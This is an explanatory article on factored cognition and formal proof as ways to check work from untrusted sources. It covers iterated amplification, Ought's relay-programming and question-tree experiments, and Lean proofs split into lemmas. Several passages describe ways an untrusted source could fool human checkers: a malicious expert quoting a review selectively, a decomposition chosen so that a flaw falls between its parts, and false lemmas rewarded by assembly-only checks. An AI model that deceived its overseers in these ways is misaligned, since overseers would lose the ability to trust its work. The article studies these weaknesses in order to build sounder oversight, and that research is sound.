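# Factored cognition and formal proof: two ways of splitting work into checkable steps

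## Two ways of splitting hard work into steps that can be checked

Factored cognition and formal proof are two ways of breaking hard intellectual work into small steps. In factored cognition, people or language models answer many short questions, mostly without knowing what the larger task is, and their answers are combined to answer the original question. In formal proof, a person or a program writes a theorem and its proof in a language with exact rules, and a computer program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Factored cognition grew out of research on AI safety in the late 2010s, and formal proof grew out of mathematical logic. Both are meant to let a person accept work from a source they have no reason to trust, because its steps have been checked.

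Suppose a city asks an AI system to compare two designs for a transit network and receives several hundred pages. No official can redo the analysis, and it would take a decade to see how the network performs, by which time the city would have built it. The officials could judge the pages by whether they look careful, but a system that learns to please them may learn only to look careful. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses transit design as an example of a task "beyond human scale", which one person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge someone else's attempt. The remaining option is to split the comparison into smaller parts. An official who cannot judge the whole may well be able to judge whether the estimate for one tunnel is based on tunnels that are really comparable.

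### Iterated amplification

This idea entered AI safety through a training problem. A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, such as correct answers to copy or scores for its own attempts. If nobody can supply correct answers or sensible scores, the system has nothing to learn from. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to build this signal from smaller judgements that people can make.

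A person, H, works on a question with several copies of a model, X, as assistants. H asks a fixed number of subquestions to help answer it, one at a time, and copies of X answer them. H then writes an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues call this group Amplify(H, X). X trains on the group's questions and answers until it can give roughly the same answers by itself, in one go. H now has better assistants, and the cycle starts again. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model, and the training as repeatedly making the model imitate this process.

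At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple pieces, and X learns to answer the harder ones directly. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.

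The model ends up imitating a tree of consultations. After one round it stands in for H alone. After two rounds it stands in for H with assistants who each do what H would do, and after three those assistants have assistants of their own. If H asks two subquestions each time, the model after n rounds stands in for a hypothetical group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 7 after three rounds and over a million after twenty. The model doesn't match this group exactly, because each round of imitation can lose some accuracy.

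Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the cycle to the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In that training, a slow search runs a neural network many times and picks better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's choice. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside standard. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that the goal exists only in how H divides questions and combines the answers.

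Their experiments were small, using five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Depending on the task, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. These results are decent evidence that the cycle can be stable, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show people can divide the tasks they care about, because the algorithm was already written to divide its task.

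Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training, and the model may reach its answers by a quite different route, treating the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because working through the pieces separately is often much slower. But it makes individual answers harder to check, because the finished model gives them without steps. Anyone who wants to check an answer has to obtain a new decomposition of it.

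### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this depends on whether hard questions can be broken into easier ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person who cannot do the whole task can still look at a piece of it and identify clear, smaller components, and that a person can do very small instances of the task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Cotra lists a much stronger condition for the method to reach arbitrarily high ability: some people, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as intelligent as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. It is hard to see how anyone would test that directly.

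Ought, a non-profit that later spun off the research assistant Elicit (Ought, *Updates*), set out to gather evidence on how far decomposition can go. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to find out whatever you can. You can also hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes too but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants of its own. Two levels of assistants make 10,101 workers including you, and three levels make just over a million, but none of them thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a group could do, and what it could not do however large it grew.

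The factored cognition hypothesis, as loosely stated in *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), holds that people can accomplish complex cognitive tasks by recursively splitting them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each easier than the task it came from. In the programming experiment the paper describes, each worker had ten minutes. On the strongest reading of the hypothesis, every cognitive task can be split into pieces of about that length. A weaker reading, that only some valuable tasks can be split this way, would still be useful and is much easier to believe.

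For a subtask to be self-contained, a worker must be able to do it without knowing what the overall task is. Goldhaber and Evans explain that if the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem should be able to solve the subtasks, and need not know that physics is involved. This is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which the engineer who designs a car's brakes knows that they are for a car and can ask how heavy it will be.

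Ought's reason for showing people so little has to do with training. Teaching a machine to deliberate requires records of people deliberating, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to have people take explicit actions while seeing very little. The record then holds nearly everything the person had to go on. A second reason, which matters more for checking, concerns how much a judge needs to see. The context of a step is everything outside it that bears on whether it is sound. A step has local checkability if it can be judged correctly from the step and its stated premises alone, which lets a stranger judge it in minutes. When a step's soundness depends on context the judge cannot see, even a careful judge may get it wrong.

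Long source material makes this harder, because a question such as "what are the largest risks in this design?" may concern a hundred-page document. Christiano and colleagues hope that a person can divide such a question, without reading the whole document, into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of it, until each piece depends on isolated facts. In July 2018, Ought reported that it had done no serious experiments yet, only informal trials with a single user, and it described the contributions it wanted as "mostly context-free".

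### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in an artificial language, and every step is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier steps. Whether a step obeys the rule depends only on its symbols, so a program can check it. Proofs in mathematical journals, by contrast, are written in prose and leave out whatever the author expects a trained reader to fill in.

A proof assistant is a program for writing formal statements and proofs and checking them. Work on AI and mathematics often uses Lean, which *How to Build Math AI* (2024), a programmer's blog post, describes as both a proof assistant and a programming language. Users do not have to trust all of Lean, because a small part of it, the kernel, checks every inference. As long as the kernel works correctly, errors elsewhere in the program cannot make Lean accept a bad proof.

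A lemma is an intermediate statement that is proved separately and then used in a larger proof. For example, to prove the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, one can factor the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. One lemma is that such a product is divisible by 2, and another is that it is divisible by 3. The theorem follows because 2 and 3 have no common factor. A person could prove the lemma about 3 without knowing about the theorem, and factored cognition requires subtasks to be independent in the same way. But the formal statement of a lemma includes its premises and definitions, whereas a sentence in prose often depends on context that nobody wrote down.

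Formalizing a claim creates a new problem, because the program checks only the formal statement and a person has to decide whether it means the same thing as the informal claim. This agreement in meaning is called faithfulness. If someone had typed n² − n by mistake, Lean would have checked a different statement, which happens to be false.

### What a split claims

The same vocabulary serves both methods. Decomposition replaces one task or claim with smaller ones whose results combine into the answer. A split is a single node of a decomposition: a parent claim, its child claims, and the claim that the children suffice for the parent. A leaf is a step that someone judges or proves directly, without splitting it further. Whoever relies on a split relies on three things:

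- the children suffice for the parent, so that if all of them are true, the parent is true;
- each leaf is right;
- whoever combines the results does it correctly, and drops, alters or double-counts nothing.

Sufficiency is the easiest to overlook. All the children can be true while the parent is false: 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, but not by 24. In OpenAI's example from computer security, a person splits the defence of a network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two kinds of attack might interact. Without the third part, the analyses of the servers and routers could both be free of mistakes and still leave the network open. A proof assistant rejects a proof that doesn't justify the step from lemmas to theorem, but in prose a person has to notice that a child is missing.

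Errors in the leaves matter more as the tree grows. If an answer needs 100 leaves, and each is right 99 times in 100 independently of the others, then all of them are right only about 37 per cent of the time. Some decompositions tolerate errors better, such as the transit comparison, where many of the leaves only add evidence. Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers to subquestions help at all, since the model can learn from even a small improvement over what a single copy of it can do. That standard is reasonable for training but too weak for someone who wants to know whether the comparison in front of them is correct.

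Combining the answers to subquestions is mechanical when the task is adding numbers. For the transit network, it also requires value judgements that the answers don't contain, such as how to weigh lower fares today against maintenance in thirty years, and which risks the city will tolerate. Two officials could receive identical answers to every subquestion, understand them all correctly, and still recommend different designs.

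The unchecked residue is whatever someone must still judge or trust after every step has passed its check. For a formal proof, it includes the kernel that checks the proof and whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. For the transit comparison, it includes the reliability of the people or models who judged the steps, and any consideration that never became a step.

### Finding a decomposition and checking one

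Decomposition can be used to produce an answer or to judge one. In factored generation, workers start with only the question and build an answer by working through subquestions. In factored evaluation, workers start with an existing answer, perhaps from an expert or a model, and break down the question of whether it is good. Generation requires someone to invent useful subquestions, which may be most of the difficulty of a hard problem. In evaluation, whoever wrote the answer can lay out the argument, and the workers can start from there.

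Finding a decomposition is separate from checking it, and the finder can be unreliable if the checker is sound. *How to Build Math AI* compares writing a formal proof to playing chess, where the possible moves at each point branch into a tree and a program searches it for a line that works. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presents an early neural network for proving theorems in Lean, which solved a number of high-school competition problems and two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a network can make thousands of bad guesses and waste only computing time, because Lean rejects them.

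Factored cognition has no such program. In iterated amplification, the same person chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, so they can easily overlook the same thing at both stages. The problem is worse if an untrusted source supplies both the decomposition and the answer. The source can then choose a split in which every part is true but the flaw is in how the parts interact. For example, a security review could have a sound section on servers and a sound section on routers, but nothing on the two together. A judge who sees one section at a time would pass both.

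## A theorem split into lemmas in a proof assistant

A proof assistant would not accept that security review without a proof that a network is sound whenever its servers and routers are sound. A small theorem shows how this works. It states that n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 12 for every integer n. For n = 2, 3 and 4, the expression equals 4 × 3 = 12, 9 × 8 = 72 and 16 × 15 = 240.

On paper, one would split 12 into 3 × 4. Write m for n²(n² − 1).

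- 3 divides m. Since n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), the factors of m include the consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1, and one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3.
- 4 divides m. If n is even, n² is a multiple of 4. If n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is a multiple of 4.
- A number divisible by 3 and by 4 is divisible by 12, because 3 and 4 have no common factor. To see this directly, write m = 3a and m = 4b. Then m = 4m − 3m = 12a − 12b = 12(a − b).

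The theorem is the parent, the claims about 3 and 4 are its children, and the last item is the claim that the children suffice. That last claim holds for every integer m and does not depend on n.

### A sketch with placeholders

In Lean, a user can write down the split before proving either child:

```lean
import Mathlib

lemma div3 (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^2 * (n^2 - 1) := by
  sorry

lemma div4 (n : ℤ) : 4 ∣ n^2 * (n^2 - 1) := by
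  sorry

theorem div12 (n : ℤ) : 12 ∣ n^2 * (n^2 - 1) := by
  have h3 := div3 n
  have h4 := div4 n
  omega
```

The top line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each statement has a name, then its premises in brackets (here only that n is an integer, written ℤ), then a colon and the claim. The vertical bar means "divides", and the proof follows the word `by`. The proof of `div12` takes the two lemmas for the given n, labels them `h3` and `h4`, and calls the tactic `omega`. A tactic is a small program that tries to build part of a proof. `omega` handles linear arithmetic on integers, so it treats the product n²(n² − 1) as one unknown number and shows that if 3 and 4 divide that number, 12 does too.

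In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean converts it into an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything, and prints a warning. In the forum thread *does lean use the proof of a lemma when applying it?*, rzeta0 (2024), a newcomer to Lean, was surprised that Lean raised no error when an example used a lemma proved only by `sorry`. Kyle Miller answered that applying a lemma uses only its statement, never its proof. Lean can therefore accept the proof of a parent theorem from its lemmas before any of the lemmas has been proved.

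A plan can therefore be tested before any work goes into its parts. Some AI provers follow this order. In *HILBERT* (2025), by Varambally, Voice and colleagues, Lean checks the assembly before the system tries to prove any of the lemmas.

It can also lead people to mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one. According to Lean's reference manual, the editor puts blue double check marks beside a theorem even if something it depends on contains `sorry`. In the sketch above, `div12` would get its check marks even if the proofs of `div3` and `div4` were both just `sorry`. The command `#print axioms div12` would reveal the gap, because it lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, which here would include `sorryAx`.

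### Filling the placeholders

To finish the proof, the user replaces each `sorry`:

```lean
lemma div3 (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^2 * (n^2 - 1) := by
  have h : ∃ k : ℤ, n = 3*k ∨ n = 3*k + 1 ∨ n = 3*k + 2 :=
    ⟨n / 3, by omega⟩
  rcases h with ⟨k, rfl | rfl | rfl⟩
  · exact ⟨3*k^2 * (9*k^2 - 1), by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨(3*k + 1)^2 * (3*k^2 + 2*k), by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨(3*k + 2)^2 * (3*k^2 + 4*k + 1), by ring⟩

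lemma div4 (n : ℤ) : 4 ∣ n^2 * (n^2 - 1) := by
  rcases Int.even_or_odd' n with ⟨k, rfl | rfl⟩
  · exact ⟨k^2 * (4*k^2 - 1), by ring⟩
  · exact ⟨(2*k + 1)^2 * (k^2 + k), by ring⟩
```

The proof of `div3` splits into the cases n = 3k, 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 instead of using consecutive numbers, and in each case it gives the quotient when the product is divided by 3. For n = 3k + 1, for example, n² − 1 = 9k² + 6k = 3(3k² + 2k), so the quotient is (3k + 1)²(3k² + 2k). The tactic `ring` confirms each quotient by expanding the brackets. The proof of `div4` does the same for even and odd n.

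Nothing in `div12` has to change. It would have worked equally well with the argument about consecutive numbers, or with any other proof of `div3`. Once both lemmas are complete, `#print axioms div12` no longer reports `sorryAx`.

### Two splits that fail

Suppose someone splits the theorem into "2 divides m" and "6 divides m", because 12 is also 2 × 6. Both lemmas are true for every n and easy to prove. As in the security review, though, the parts don't suffice, because 6 is divisible by 2 and by 6 but not by 12. `omega` therefore fails, and Lean reports an error in the proof of `div12` even though both lemmas are complete.

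Lean has rejected only this particular proof. The theorem is still true, and a user could repair the assembly by proving it from scratch without the two lemmas. That proof would be valid, but the split would have contributed nothing to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, rule this out in their AI prover by requiring the proof of the parent to use every lemma in the split.

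A split into "3 divides m" and "8 divides m" has the opposite problem, because the lemmas suffice but the second is false. A number divisible by 3 and by 8 is divisible by 24 and so by 12, so with `sorry` in both lemmas, `omega` succeeds and the assembly passes. But at n = 2 the product is 12, which is not divisible by 8, so no proof can replace the second lemma's `sorry`. A false lemma can make the assembly easier because it assumes more than is true, so rewarding a system only for assemblies that pass would create an incentive to propose false lemmas.

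Lean rejects every attempted proof of the lemma, but it would also reject bad proofs of a true lemma, so the rejections don't show that the lemma is false. A counterexample does, and one is easy to find here because the lemma fails at 2, 6, 10 and every fourth integer after that. A test of twenty random integers would miss all the counterexamples about three times in a thousand. Li and colleagues run this kind of test on every proposed lemma and discard the whole split if any lemma fails. Passing the test doesn't prove a lemma, though. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime holds for every integer n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is 41².

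A third kind of bad split passes every check but makes no progress. For example, "12 divides m" can be split into "1 divides m" and "12 divides m". Both lemmas are true and together they imply the theorem, but the second is the theorem itself. Soundness doesn't require the lemmas to be easier to prove than the theorem, so whoever is looking for a proof has to make sure they are.

### What the kernel checks

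Tactics such as `omega` and `ring` are convenient ways of writing proofs in Lean. Lean turns every proof, with or without tactics, into a single expression in a small formal language, and its kernel checks only that expression.

The basic unit of a formal proof is a judgement, which lists some hypotheses and then a conclusion. Logicians put the sign ⊢ between them and read it as "entails". With m again standing for n²(n² − 1), the three parts of the split are:

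```text
n : ℤ                   ⊢   3 ∣ m
n : ℤ                   ⊢   4 ∣ m
n : ℤ,  3 ∣ m,  4 ∣ m   ⊢  12 ∣ m
```

Everything the conclusion may rely on is to the left of the ⊢ sign. The false lemma about 8 is true for odd n, because n − 1 and n + 1 are then consecutive even numbers and one of them is a multiple of 4. So "n : ℤ, n is odd ⊢ 8 ∣ m" is a correct judgement, and someone could prove it as a lemma. But using it in `div12` would require a proof that n is odd, and there isn't one for a general n. In a prose proof, a writer could easily carry "8 divides it" from a passage about odd numbers into one about all numbers. In Lean, the hypothesis stays attached to the lemma wherever anyone uses it, which is a large part of why a formal step can be checked alone.

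The kernel derives new judgements from old ones by fixed rules. One rule says that if some hypotheses entail "A implies B", and the same hypotheses entail A, then they entail B. To apply it, the kernel only has to check that the two A's match. This check is the same whether A and B are about prime numbers or the sizes of infinite sets.

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that the kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the type the user claimed. When comparing them, the kernel can replace a defined term with its definition and do calculations, such as reducing 2 + 2 to 4. If the types still don't match, it rejects the proof.

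The rule that makes lemmas possible is called cut. Writing Γ for any list of hypotheses, it says:

```text
from   Γ ⊢ A   and   Γ, A ⊢ B   conclude   Γ ⊢ B
```

By the cut rule, if A follows from the hypotheses, and B follows from the hypotheses together with A, then B follows from the hypotheses alone. Two applications of cut turn the three judgements above into the theorem, one removing "3 ∣ m" from the left of the last line and the other removing "4 ∣ m". Lean does the same by treating a proof that uses a lemma as a function that takes a proof of the lemma as input. The kernel checks that the input has the right type and then applies the function.

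After a cut, a proof that uses the lemma needs only its statement. The kernel checks the proof of `div3` once, however many later theorems use it, and records the statement under that name. When `div12` uses `div3`, the kernel looks up that statement. Definitions are less isolated, because the kernel sometimes has to expand them to compare two statements, and changing a definition can break distant theorems.

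### Trusting only the kernel

Proof assistants keep the trusted part small in two main ways, and both allow an untrusted program to find the proof.

Robin Milner developed one of these designs in the 1970s, in a system called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). His first version, at Stanford in 1972, kept a full record of every proof. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that these records easily filled the computer's memory. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, didn't need them. It had a data type, `thm`, for theorems, and the only functions that could create a `thm` were the rules of inference. Users could write programs of any complexity to search for proofs, but a program could produce a theorem only by calling those functions. In *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, Paulson (2012) quotes the promise in the system's 1979 preface that "all values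 of type thm must be theorems". The proof assistant Isabelle still works this way. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), a bug in one of its tools cannot create a false theorem and leads only to an error message when the kernel rejects the proof.

LCF also had tactics, which worked backwards from the goal. According to *Isabelle*, a paper on the proof assistant of that name, a tactic reduces a goal to zero or more subgoals, and once the user has solved them all, the system builds the corresponding proof forwards from the rules. So whatever route the search took, splitting a theorem has to produce a chain of inferences from the leaves of the proof tree to the theorem at its root.

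The other design keeps the proof. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs in a simple language that a small, separate program can check. Lean does this. For Paulson, the main attraction is that someone who absolutely distrusts the proof can write the checker, and then has to trust only their own program and the logic.

This is an advantage over LCF when accepting work from an untrusted source. An LCF system guarantees its theorems while it runs, so a sceptical recipient has to run the author's script again inside that system and trust its kernel. A Lean user can export the finished proof to a file and give it to a checker that shares no code with Lean. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs, lists more than thirty, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Kernels can have bugs, and a theorem's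 statement can differ from what its author meant, but neither problem depends on how the proof was found.

### Checking is cheap and search is not

The proof of `div3` contains three quotients, such as (3k + 2)²(3k² + 4k + 1). Someone has to find them by algebra, software or a lucky guess, but checking them takes a few lines of multiplication. *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 2001) recommends building automatic provers around this difference by keeping the search separate from the inference.

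The gap between the time needed to write a proof and the time needed to check it grows with the difficulty of the theorem. Mathlib took a large community years to write. Lean Kernel Arena reports that the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to re-check all of it, a 5.9-gigabyte file, and the fastest independent checker needs 63 seconds. But one 1.2-megabyte file in the arena's performance tests takes the official kernel 35 seconds, about eighty times as long per megabyte as Mathlib.

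Finding a proof can take far more than that for a single exercise. In the strongest configuration that Varambally and colleagues tested on high-school competition problems, problems that needed splitting took an average of 939 language-model calls and about 3.6 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that the models read and write). The hardest took 22.8 million tokens. Most of the tokens went on attempts, corrections and abandoned splits that are not in the final proof, so the person who receives the proof never has to read them.

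## Ought's relay programming and question trees, 2018–2019

An AI prover's failed attempts use only computing time. But when people do the subtasks, each of them has to read the others' work before adding anything, and no kernel rejects their mistakes. Ought had both problems in its first group experiments, in 2018 and 2019.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. Ben Goldhaber led the project, and the idea came from Buck Shlegeris. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed their code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a program to solve. A relay ended when a player computed an answer that the site accepted.

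The rules didn't say how to divide a problem, because Ought wanted to see how players would cooperate when the time limit was their only reason to. A hard problem can take ten minutes just to read and understand, so most players could contribute only if an earlier player had prepared a smaller task.

One of the simpler problems asks in how many ways one can write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. For 100 there are more than 190 million, so a player needs an idea before writing any code. One idea is to let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n with no term larger than k. Such a sum either has no term equal to k, or has one, and removing it leaves a sum for n − k. This gives the rule

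```text
p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k)
```

and the answer to the problem is p(100, 99). A player who found the rule could leave it in the notes with the request "write a function that computes this", and the next player wouldn't need to know what it was for.

Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers took part and started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. The programmers solved four problems in 48 hours of work. Ought's December 2018 count is slightly lower, with 98 players and 281 turns in about 47 hours.

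Solving only four of the 40 problems is weaker evidence against relay programming than it seems, because some of the problems might have stayed unsolved if one person had spent the same time on them. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would need between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. Spread evenly, 48 hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, and the 15 problems with short chains got 50 minutes at most.

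The relays differed widely in how far they got:

| Problem | Length of relay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 people | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 turns | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved, with a bug in one line of the code |

Three turns take at most half an hour, so the players who solved Prize Strings were about as fast as one person would have been. In the longest relay, 41 players spent up to seven hours on a problem and did not solve it.

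That problem was about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program recorded which digits it had seen, but one line wrongly marked the first digit of each number as not seen. A program with this bug misses 9876543210, for example, because the 9 appears only at the start. The line was still in the code when it reached the last player. Goldhaber and Evans think the bug probably explains the failure, since the code was large and each player had at most ten minutes to find the mistake.

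Project Euler kept the players from accepting a wrong answer, but it checks only the final number and doesn't show which line of the program is wrong. Lean shows an error at the step where a proof fails. The players could have built something similar. Only one ten-digit number meets the conditions, and the faulty program would have counted none, so a test on ten-digit numbers would have exposed the bug in seconds. Writing tests for subproblems was one of the strategies that Ought thought had helped in other relays.

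### When a handover worked

One player later described taking over problems that others had started. On some problems, the player could understand the question and the work so far quickly enough to carry on, but on others the player spent the whole turn reading a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. The most productive turns began with a specific task. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, someone had noted that the solution needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, and the player could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

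A primality test makes a good subtask for the same reason that "3 divides m" makes a good lemma. It can be described in a sentence, the person doing it needs no other information, and whoever uses the result can ignore how it was obtained. Watching the players led Goldhaber to a similar conclusion, that anyone dividing a problem should decide early what each part will return to the person who asked for it.

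The same player pointed out that finding a bug, by contrast, often requires understanding both the problem and the code, and that no earlier player can convey that understanding in a short note. To make the notes easier to read, players labelled their contributions and struck out text that others could skip. In one relay, they spent several turns just tidying the document and writing down what to do next.

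Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay programming is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They say "probably" because they made no rigorous comparison. Most volunteers played only a few times, and Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of trying to make progress themselves. Some volunteers could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time, so it is hard to attribute a failure to decomposition.

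The relay also tested the factored cognition hypothesis only loosely. Players could read the whole problem and everything earlier players had written, so nothing prevented one strong programmer from solving a problem more or less alone. The relay is better evidence about checking, because it shows that a mistake in inherited work can remain after dozens of competent people have read it if none has the time or means to test it.

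### The first question trees

That same autumn, Ought tried a stricter arrangement with Mosaic, its web app for question trees. Each user sees one question in a separate workspace and can't see the rest of the tree. The user can answer the question directly or ask subquestions, which open new workspaces for other people.

Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, nearly all on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. In most sessions, people had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of them.

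The short deadline made people frantic, which Ought thought made the task unnecessarily hard. It became more hopeful about limiting the text that passed through a workspace, for example to 400 characters in and out, and giving people time to think. It also introduced "oracles", participants with the full background and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works and left the rest to the other participants. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it doubted that these sessions had reached the difficult part.

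### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant now had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

The size of the trees was part of the reason. Answering any interesting question took an enormous number of workspaces, and Ought could reduce that number only by having oracles answer for entire branches while ordinary participants worked on the hardest ones. Someone then has to pick the hardest branches. An obvious candidate is an opponent who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails, which already brings the exercise close to factored evaluation.

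Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, is easier than solving it. If an expert or a machine-learning system can already give good answers, and someone can tell them from bad ones, rebuilding those answers from tiny steps wastes effort.

Ought had another reason, which concerned training. A model can learn to copy a record of people producing an answer, but when it can't copy the record exactly, the record doesn't show which deviations are harmless and which are serious. A procedure for comparing answers makes that distinction, so it can supply a reward for training.

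### A judge and two experts

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a text but could read at most 650 characters of it, roughly a short paragraph. A typical question was what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts could read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong but plausible answer. The judge didn't know which expert was honest. This artificial gap in reading stood in for the gap between a person and an AI system that knows far more.

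The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Suppose the judge asks whether the reviewer likes the singing. The honest expert says no and the malicious one says yes, so the judge faces a smaller version of the original problem. In Ought's design, a different judge then had to decide between the two replies in a new instance of the game, and could also ask questions. The process could end only when some judge chose an answer without asking anything further.

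The experts could say almost anything, but they couldn't lie about a quotation or its place in the text, so every chain of questions could end in something a judge could trust. A real quotation can still mislead. If a review says "his label calls it a flawless debut", the malicious expert can quote only the last three words. A judge who sees only those words has no reason to doubt them and has to think to ask what comes before them.

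A successful test would have shown judges consistently picking the honest answer, even against a very capable malicious expert. Later in 2019, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown this. It had expected players to discover good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win. Players found some useful tactics, but many suited only these rules and album reviews, and Ought's own staff found it hard to do better. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem steadily.

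Two of the strategies people proposed address who should supply the decomposition. In one, the judge always asks the experts what procedure to use to decide between the answers, then follows it. In the other, each expert sets out a complete argument in advance, in a standard format where claims rest on smaller claims, and judges check both arguments. The second is closer to formal proof, where whoever wants a theorem accepted has to supply all the steps. Ought didn't consider any of the strategies sufficient alone.

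Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore began exploring giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. Using three people triples the work, but if each makes a mistake one time in ten, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. Voting helps much less against a quotation chosen to mislead, because whatever fools one judge is likely to fool the others too.

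### Trees that don't finish

These experiments had little capacity for extra work. Ought had moved to evaluation partly to avoid large trees, but found that evaluation produced them too. If every judge used all six questions, a tree would have 6 subquestions on its first level, 36 on its second and 216 on its third.

In what Ought called an extreme example, a tree grew to 42 subquestions. Twenty-two participants completed 195 assignments on it, but after more than two months nobody had chosen an answer to the original question. A question tree needs a person at every node, and a judge who has asked a question can't decide until someone answers it. An unfinished tree also can't show whether a strategy leads to the right answer.

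Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest expert and the malicious expert agree on one path down the tree, play out only that path, and accept each other's answers everywhere else. On a tree with three full levels, they need 3 subquestions instead of 258.

The drawback is that nobody checks the steps off the path. If the malicious expert's case has one bad step, the honest expert has to find it and steer the game there. Anyone relying on the result is trusting the honest expert to do this, whereas in a full tree the judges would eventually reach every step.

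Ought also stopped expecting strategies to emerge from play and planned instead to design them in-house and test them in stages, starting with trees one level deep. In a study published that January (Ought, 2020), participants checked arguments about movie reviews one step at a time.

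## Ought's test of arguments checked one step at a time, 2020

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues, reports Ought's test of whether people who each see a single step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. Every argument was complete before any judge saw it, as a proof is when it reaches Lean's kernel. Judges no longer had to think of questions or wait for answers, so no tree could stall.

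### From a film review to a tree of claims

Each trial started with a random review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated that opinion as the correct answer.

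The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false. The case consisted of a few subclaims that supported the main claim, or root claim, and short quotes from the review that supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes against each step. A rebuttal might show, for example, that a supporting quote meant something different in context. The second expert could use only Ebert's words and could not explain why they mattered.

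Ought calls this a depth-2 tree. It has one step from the subclaims to the root claim and one step from the quotes to each subclaim, for an average of 4.2 steps per tree. For comparison, Ought made two simpler versions of each tree. In the depth-1 version, the quotes and rebuttals are directly under the root claim. The depth-0 version has only the root claim, with no evidence.

Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the tree. Some saw the root claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim, a leaf of the tree, with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was given the quotes. In debate, a related method for supervising AI systems, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner.

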